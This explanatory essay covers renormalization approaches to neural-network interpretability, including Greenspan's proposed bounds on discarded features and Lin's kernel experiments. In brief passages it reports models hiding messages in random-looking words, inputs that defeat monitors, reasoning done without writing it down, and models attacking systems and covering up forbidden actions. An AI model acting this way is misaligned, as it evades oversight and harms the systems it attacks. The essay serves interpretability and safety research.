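Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Their network compressed images of digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers, using 15,680 weights. After training, they measured the Fisher information of each weight, which is how sharply the output responds to a small change in that weight. They treated this as the scale, deleted every weight whose Fisher information was below a cutoff, and raised the cutoff in steps. The network still rebuilt the digits well with more than half the weights gone. The error stayed almost flat up to a cutoff of about 0.1,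 where there was a gap between the insensitive weights and the rest, and then rose steeply. Soon after that, the method did worse than the common practice of deleting the smallest weights.

So the researchers found a real division between weights that mattered and weights that didn't, without using any notion of distance inside the network. But this was a crude kind of renormalization, because they deleted some weights without adjusting the rest, which is like removing every second magnet from the chain without recalculating the coupling.

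Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2024), in *NCoder*, asked how much statistical detail it takes to produce a recognisable digit. They fixed the autoencoder's code in advance to contain only certain averages over the images: the average brightness of each pixel, how pairs of pixels vary together, and how triples do. They found that a network could generate digits from these three levels of detail alone, and that the digits could still be classified correctly.

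A Gaussian has only the first two levels, so one non-Gaussian correction was enough for the network. Physicists want an expansion to behave this way, with a few terms accounting for nearly all of the result. Greenspan and Vaintrob describe Berman's results as an improvement on the NTK limit, but neither experiment used a network in that limit for comparison.

They also warn readers not to expect the results to carry far beyond MNIST. Gaussian methods happen to learn MNIST well, which Vaintrob called "a big accident" in the comments. A three-pixel example shows what such methods can miss. If two pixels are each set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip and the third is their product, any two of the pixels are uncorrelated. A Gaussian model therefore can't distinguish the three from random noise, even though the first two determine the third exactly. Language has many regularities that depend on several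 words at once, and a model that captured only correlations between pairs of words would miss most of them.

### The regulator, the tiger and the tangent

A field theorist among the readers objected that "you can't just renormalize, you need to define a regulator first". A regulator is the rule by which physicists leave out the part of a theory that they don't trust, such as all energies above some cutoff. They then adjust the theory's constants so that the predictions don't depend on the arbitrary choice of cutoff. A good regulator has a justification. For example, a physicist may cut off high energies because the theory was only meant for low ones. The reader asked what the regulator was for a neural network and what justified it, and suspected that depth over width instead measured how fast a series of corrections shrinks.

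The authors answered that the ratio of depth to width was one cutoff and a scale in the data was another, and that they were writing about the subject mainly to find out how the two fit together. They added that one can coarse-grain a lattice in many ways without first removing any infinities, and that in Roberts and Yaida's work each coarse-graining step passes a distribution through one more layer.

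Roberts and Yaida call the ratio of depth to width a cutoff, but they use it to mark where their approximation stops working. In the chain of magnets, the cutoff is the spacing between the remaining spins, which shows which details have been removed. Someone interpreting a network needs this second kind of cutoff, which the depth-to-width ratio doesn't provide.

Another reader asked whether the method assumes too much uniformity in a trained network, treating it like a gas when it might be more like an animal. The reader imagined being given chemical readings over time from every tiny cube of a tiger's body, with the cubes in random order. Field theory might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but the reader asked whether it could also discover that the tiger has cells and tissues, and "put the tiger back together".

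Vaintrob replied that neither he nor Greenspan thinks trained AI systems are close to Gaussian as a whole. He expects a hierarchy of increasingly fine descriptions, in which a theory of this kind covers the difference between one level and the next. He gave the example of a semiconductor. Physicists first work out how the regular crystal behaves, which gives them a background theory. To study one impurity, they model the nearest few impurities individually and treat the distant ones as statistical noise. Vaintrob would like to explain a network's behaviour in the same way, as a few particular circuits on top of a properly renormalized background that accounts for everything else.

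He said that he was probably more optimistic about this picture and that Greenspan was "more nuanced". They agreed on the smaller claim that understanding nearly Gaussian systems would help fill gaps in other interpretations. As an easy first step, Vaintrob suggested modeling the error that an interpretation leaves as nearly Gaussian noise, on the assumption that it has no structure beyond correlations. Researchers usually report only the size of this error. If the assumption failed when checked, they would know that the interpretation had missed something.

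The semiconductor example only partly answers the question. Physicists know the crystal's structure and can locate the impurities before they start, but the person with the shuffled tiger can't do either. Field theory might handle the background very well once somebody had found the circuits, but finding them is most of the work of interpretability.

The third objection came from a computer scientist, who pointed out that you have to decide what counts as noise before you can remove it, and that nothing inside the network settles this. Checking whether a detail changes the model's prediction of the next word can mislead, because a chatbot might go off on a tangent and then return to the subject. The tangent changes many predictions but may not matter. People care about a model's effect on the world, which is hard to measure. The computer scientist wondered whether people who could measure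 it would still need elaborate interpretability tools, since they can notice that a chatbot is flattering its users without field theory.

The first half of this seems right. Physicists also have to choose which measurements of the chain of magnets are interesting before any detail can be irrelevant, and the same goes for the features that Greenspan and colleagues call relevant or irrelevant. The second half is weaker, because some behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as deliberate deception, might not show up in the outputs until it was too late.

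### Universality and scaling laws

Theorists have since made some progress on the question of scale. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, take it from the kernel. Any function that a network might learn is a sum of basic patterns, which the kernel ranks from the easiest to learn to the hardest. For many real datasets, the strength λ of the k-th pattern falls off as a power law, k^−(1+α). After training on P examples, a nearly Gaussian network has learned a fraction

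λ / (λ + κ/P)

of each pattern, where κ is set by the amount of noise in the training. The strong patterns come through almost whole and the weak ones hardly at all, and the boundary between them lies at a rank proportional to P^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.2, for instance, ten times as much data lets the network learn about 6.8 times as many patterns. The patterns it hasn't learned make up the remaining error, which shrinks as a power of the amount of data. That is a scaling law.

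A pattern's rank also gives the theory a proper cutoff. Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the hardest patterns first, rescale the remaining ranks, and repeat until they reach the boundary of what the network can learn. They add a weak interaction, which could come from finite width or a change in the error measure used in training, and find that it grows along the flow. A single exponent would describe that growth in an ordinary field theory, but here the interaction couples all the patterns at once, and the researchers can only confine the exponent to a range, which they call a scaling interval.

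More data moves the boundary towards the hard end of the list, so there are fewer patterns to remove and the interaction grows less. Two networks that behave differently with little data because their interactions differ should therefore approach the same Gaussian process as the data increase. The calculation derives this form of universality rather than assuming it, and also gives the leading correction to the Gaussian scaling law.

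These networks are much simpler than a large language model. They are fully connected, have a single output and interact only weakly, and they are trained by noisy gradient descent until they reach equilibrium. According to the paper, a similar derivation should work for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but only when they are close to their own version of the infinite-width limit. Using this universality for interpretation also poses a problem, because the networks become alike by approaching a Gaussian process, and in the strict limit their hidden layers learn nothing.

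Ringel and colleagues explain why a complete solution is unlikely. If a simple linear equation described every trained transformer, transformers would be equivalent to linear models, which researchers studied for decades without getting anything that performed like a transformer. They suggest that theorists settle for statistics. Their example is 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles where the goal is to find values of many yes-or-no variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. No known method solves every large puzzle quickly, but physicists can predict from the ratio of conditions to variables whether a typical one will be hard, though the prediction may be wrong for a particular puzzle. Most of the field theory described here also averages over random weights or datasets, while a safety researcher usually has one particular network to explain.

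## Interpreting a network at several levels of detail

In the March 2025 roadmap and the February 2026 paper that grew out of it, Greenspan starts with the problem of explaining a single trained network. She takes from renormalization what an interpreter should state before anyone trusts the explanation: its level of detail, what matters at that level, and how much the omitted detail could change. She doesn't claim that the network obeys a field theory.

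Greenspan uses "implicit renormalization" for the coarse-graining that a network does to the data as it trains and runs. In explicit renormalization, an interpreter afterwards turns the network's internals into something a person can read.

### The network's cutoff and the interpreter's

Her clearest example of implicit renormalization is a diffusion model, which generates images. To train one, programmers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until only noise remains. Fine texture disappears first and the overall composition last. The network learns to undo one step at a time, so when it starts from pure noise, it produces the layout early and the edges and textures later. The noise level plays the same role as the distance between spins in the chain of magnets. Greenspan and colleagues cite experiments in which Antonio Sclocchi and his co-authors partly noised images and had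 a network remove the noise. At a critical noise level, the chance that the restored image showed the original kind of object dropped to zero. Sclocchi's team had predicted this from artificial data with a built-in hierarchy.

The designers of a diffusion model choose its series of noise levels, but a language model has no such built-in scale. A model reading a story has to keep track of things that change slowly, such as the setting and the speaker's mood, as well as the grammar of the current phrase. One candidate for scale is therefore the length of text over which a feature stays the same. Another is the kernel's ranking of patterns from easy to hard. Greenspan and colleagues warn that these two scales may not agree, and they regard relating them as a core problem.

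Sparse autoencoders are an example of explicit renormalization. As the dictionary grows, a "scientist" feature splits into features for individual scientists, so dictionary size controls the level of detail. A researcher could also adjust the level of detail by grouping neurons into fewer or more clusters, or by keeping only the strongest patterns in a kernel.

A network's implicit cutoff is the point past which distinctions are too fine for it to have learned, given its limited size and training. A large dictionary can keep splitting features past this point, because each split slightly reduces the reconstruction error, but the new features describe noise. An interpreter can always stop at a coarser level, but has to follow the network's own groupings to get there. If a network groups Einstein with other scientists, an interpretation that groups him with other Germans could look tidy and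 still give wrong predictions about the next name. Greenspan wrote in the roadmap that a mismatch like this would mean the interpreter had either added human concepts or lost some of the network's structure.

Two newer kinds of autoencoder seem to find an order from coarse to fine. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and the small ones learn the general features. Matching-pursuit autoencoders pick the direction that best explains the activations, subtract its contribution and repeat, and the early picks also tend to be general. Greenspan and colleagues take the agreement between the two methods as evidence that the order is in the network itself. But both methods first capture whatever reduces the error most, and general features will often do that even if the network has no hierarchy.

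### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Greenspan and colleagues admire how sparse autoencoders were developed. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data to study superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores them in overlapping directions. Less than a year later, interpretability researchers could use sparse autoencoders to separate those directions in real models.

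The tool has several faults, though. Two training runs can produce different dictionaries for the same network. A dictionary can miss important features that are entangled with others. The tool also assumes that every feature is a straight direction, whereas networks that learn clock arithmetic arrange the numbers in circles. The usual tests score a substitute by how well it preserves the network's performance, so a feature might pass by tracking something that merely accompanies what the network uses.

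In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that networks need untangling and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model they studied most, were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the model's architecture, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements make 99–100% of that layer's neurons interpretable, with no change in size or training data. The argument is an informal working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, researchers won't have to choose a dictionary size, but they will still have far too many neurons to read one by one, and any summary will leave things out.

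### A bound on what was left out

Greenspan and colleagues therefore want a method to do more than produce a good list of features. The interpreter supplies some features, a scale that orders them from fine to coarse, and a cutoff. They also choose at least one quantity to preserve, such as accuracy on a task or the score on a test for deception, and specify the acceptable error. The method should return fewer features, ranked by their effect on that quantity, and a bound on how much the discarded features could change it.

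Call the quantity X, the retained features c and the discarded ones z. Separation of scales means that

|X(c, z) − X(c, z′)| ≤ ε

for any two settings z and z′ of the discarded part. In words, changes confined to the discarded part can move X by at most ε.

Average error doesn't give that assurance. Suppose a tool discards 10,000 features, and each can push a danger score up or down by 0.001. If they act independently, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If they all push the same way, it moves by 10. That would essentially never happen by chance, so a researcher could test ordinary inputs for years without seeing it. But an attacker might find an input that lines the features up, or a model might have learned to coordinate them. Greenspan and colleagues mention models that hide messages in apparently random words, and assumptions about noise that fail on unfamiliar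 inputs. A reader of the roadmap worried that if a network has, say, six stable coarse descriptions and people check only one, information could pass unseen in the others. Greenspan doubted that anyone could list every description, but agreed that checking several would help.

In physics the bound usually comes from locality, meaning that things mostly affect their neighbours. In the chain of magnets, the removed spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so once you know those two, learning s₂ adds no information about the rest of the chain. Greenspan and colleagues want the same relation between the coarse and fine features of a network, and call it hierarchical conditional independence.

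They propose bounds of this kind but don't prove one for any real model, and they expect rigorous versions to come first in toy models. The version they think reasonably achievable is probabilistic, which is weaker than the "worst-case guarantees" in their title. This matters in the example above, where the improbable case causes the harm. For real models, they suggest disturbing the discarded features and measuring how far X moves. Such a test can refute a claimed bound but can't establish one, since the worst disturbance may be one nobody tried.

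### A toy model, a tool and four ways to fail

Greenspan and colleagues plan two products, which follow the history of sparse autoencoders. The first is a toy model of renormalization. Researchers would train small networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy and study how features combine and blur as the scale changes. The second is a general renormalization tool that would apply what they learn to interpreting real models at an adjustable level of detail. They would like it to outperform sparse autoencoders on every count. They expect to begin more modestly, by working out what existing tools already do that resembles renormalization, and they concede that the finished tool may need too much computing power to run on the largest models.

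They also consider what it would mean if discarding fine detail changed the quantity an interpreter wanted to preserve. The interpreter may have ordered features along a scale the network doesn't use, or put the cutoff at the wrong level. The measure of relevance may not match the detail the computation needs. Or the interpreter may have discarded a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, one that shrinks under coarse-graining but still controls large-scale behaviour.

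Physicists know this last problem from magnets in more than four dimensions, which exist only on paper. Near the transition, the energy of a magnet with magnetisation m is roughly

−(r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴

where r measures how far the magnet is below its critical temperature. The energy is lowest at m = √(r/u). In more than four dimensions u shrinks with every coarse-graining step, so it counts as irrelevant and it is tempting to set it to zero. But u is in the denominator. Without it the energy has no lowest point and the predicted magnetisation is infinite.

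A feature like u would rank near the bottom by size, so Greenspan and colleagues advise choosing preserved quantities that would expose it. That works best for dangers someone has already thought of, and Greenspan isn't sure it works for all of those. She wrote in the roadmap that a notion as abstract as deception may not correspond to anything natural inside a network.

### Distance, direction and explanation

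Greenspan acknowledged in the roadmap that networks have no hierarchy of well-separated scales like the one in physics. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics partly because a ten-metre bridge is about a hundred billion times longer than an atom, whereas a paragraph is perhaps a hundred times longer than a word. Greenspan also acknowledged that networks have no natural measure of distance. In a language model, for example, a mechanism called attention lets a word interact directly with another one pages earlier.

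She replied to a reader on this point that long-range connections only change the kind of renormalization one needs, and that a lot depends on how one measures closeness. Physicists already renormalize systems with long-range forces. They also find that very different ways of coarse-graining often lead to the same large-scale theory, though in some cases only one of several gives sensible predictions. Still, the bound in the chain of magnets comes from locality. Without locality, a bound for networks would have to come from something else, and nobody has yet shown what.

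The same reader found the idea interesting but was sceptical that it would work. Greenspan answered that she wasn't trying to reverse renormalization. A network can be coarse-grained in many ways, none of which can be undone, but the same is true in the physics of materials, where the method is still useful. She also thought that the interesting phase transitions in a network, such as the change from memorising examples to generalising from them, were still worth classifying even though networks have many transitions.

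Another reader objected to Greenspan's description of training as a flow from a coarse description to a finer one. The reader thought the flow ran the other way, because a network turns a detailed input into a simple label and generalises by throwing away irrelevant detail. Greenspan agreed that this happens when a network processes an input, although she thought the later layers could also be seen as adding finer distinctions. But during training, she said, the network gains structure. Work on Bayesian renormalization by her co-author David Berman and his colleagues supports her view, since learning from more data is the reverse of coarse-graining in their equations.

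Both readings are reasonable, which complicates the programme. A parameter that grows along a flow in one direction shrinks in the other, so reversing the flow swaps the relevant and irrelevant parameters. Until researchers choose a scale and its direction, an interpreter can't use the label "irrelevant" to decide what is safe to discard.

The philosopher Elena Castellani and her co-authors argued in 2023 that the mathematics of renormalization can't explain a physical phenomenon without additional physical facts. Carbon dioxide and a magnet share an exponent near their critical points, for instance, but the theory they share doesn't determine which of them is a gas. Castellani and her co-authors were answering Margaret Morrison, who held that the structure of fixed points is enough to explain how large-scale behaviour emerges. Greenspan thinks much of Castellani's argument applies to networks.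 Two language models could follow the same scaling law, for example, while only one of them lied to its users. Greenspan leaves open which extra facts an explanation of networks would need, but they must include the training data.

### What researchers have tried

Jennifer Lin, who works at PrincInt and co-authored the 2026 paper, ran the most detailed experiment. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed the neural tangent kernel of trained networks. These networks are far from the limit in which the kernel predicts their behaviour, but Lin guessed that it might still reveal their features. Each of the kernel's leading patterns, or eigenvectors, assigns a number to every input in a dataset, as a feature would.

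Lin began with a network whose workings were already known. It takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 28 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 29. It first memorised its training examples, and some time later its accuracy on new ones jumped from 0% to 100%, an effect called grokking. The trained network represents a and b as waves of 14 different frequencies, then combines these into waves in a + b and a − b.

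The strengths of the kernel's patterns fell sharply after the 56th pattern and again after the 112th. The first 56 patterns matched the waves in a and b, and the next 56 matched the waves in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first group scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b. Random patterns scored about 1.8. The match with a + b rose during training, most quickly at about the time grokking began.

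This is the kind of natural cutoff that Greenspan hopes to find, but it can mislead. The first group was there before training, because it comes from the way the data encode a and b, so a sharp drop doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. An interpreter who stopped at the first drop would also lose the answer, which depends on the weaker patterns. If a and b are each equally likely to be any of the 29 numbers, neither alone gives any information about the remainder, so adding a function of a to a function of b produces nothing that correlates with whether the remainder is, say, 7.

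Lin found similar matches in a small transformer, then studied Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters. The dataset was 1,024 passages from simple children's stories, each 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the kernel's top 25 patterns and checked whether any tracked the grammar of the word the model predicted next. For comparison, Lin also tested the top 25 directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Lin used half the passages to choose the best pattern for each grammatical feature and the other half to score it. The score is the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

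| Feature of the predicted word | Best kernel pattern | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than a simple method on 13 of the 14 features that Lin tracked, but its average advantage over all 14 was small, at about 0.03. Lin didn't compare the kernel with a sparse autoencoder, because 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one, and considers the kernel's ability to work with so little data an advantage. The results are also only correlations, because Lin did not change any of the patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changed, and a bound on discarded features would depend on that.

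Other members of the group have worked on pieces of the two planned products. Ari Brill released code in 2026 that generates artificial datasets with a known hierarchy. The code builds on percolation, a model in which sites on a grid join at random into clusters, with smaller clusters inside the large ones. Berman and Alexander Stapleton proposed a scale for language based on tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the units a model reads. Common tokenisers start from single characters and keep merging neighbours that often appear together into longer pieces, much as physicists merge spins into blocks.

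Greenspan worked with Andrew Mack, Theodore Ehrenborg, Patrick Leask and Lucas Teixeira on probabilistic sparse autoencoders, which arrange features in a branching graph instead of a flat list. Their paper was under review in February 2026. Of all this work, this method comes closest to the general tool because it builds the hierarchy into the dictionary from the start.

### The large laboratories change course

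While Greenspan's group was developing this programme, two of the largest interpretability teams were moving away from the ambition behind it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That team now prioritizes work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

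Lindsey gives practical reasons. People have monitored models largely by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

Greenspan's programme has no timetable, and nothing it has produced so far would meet an 18-month deadline. But it overlaps with Anthropic's agenda. Lindsey's list of new directions for Anthropic includes studying how models think at different levels of abstraction, and the team also wants monitors that read a model's activations directly. Any such monitor is a coarse description of the model, so the people who rely on it would want to know how much could happen in the part it ignores.
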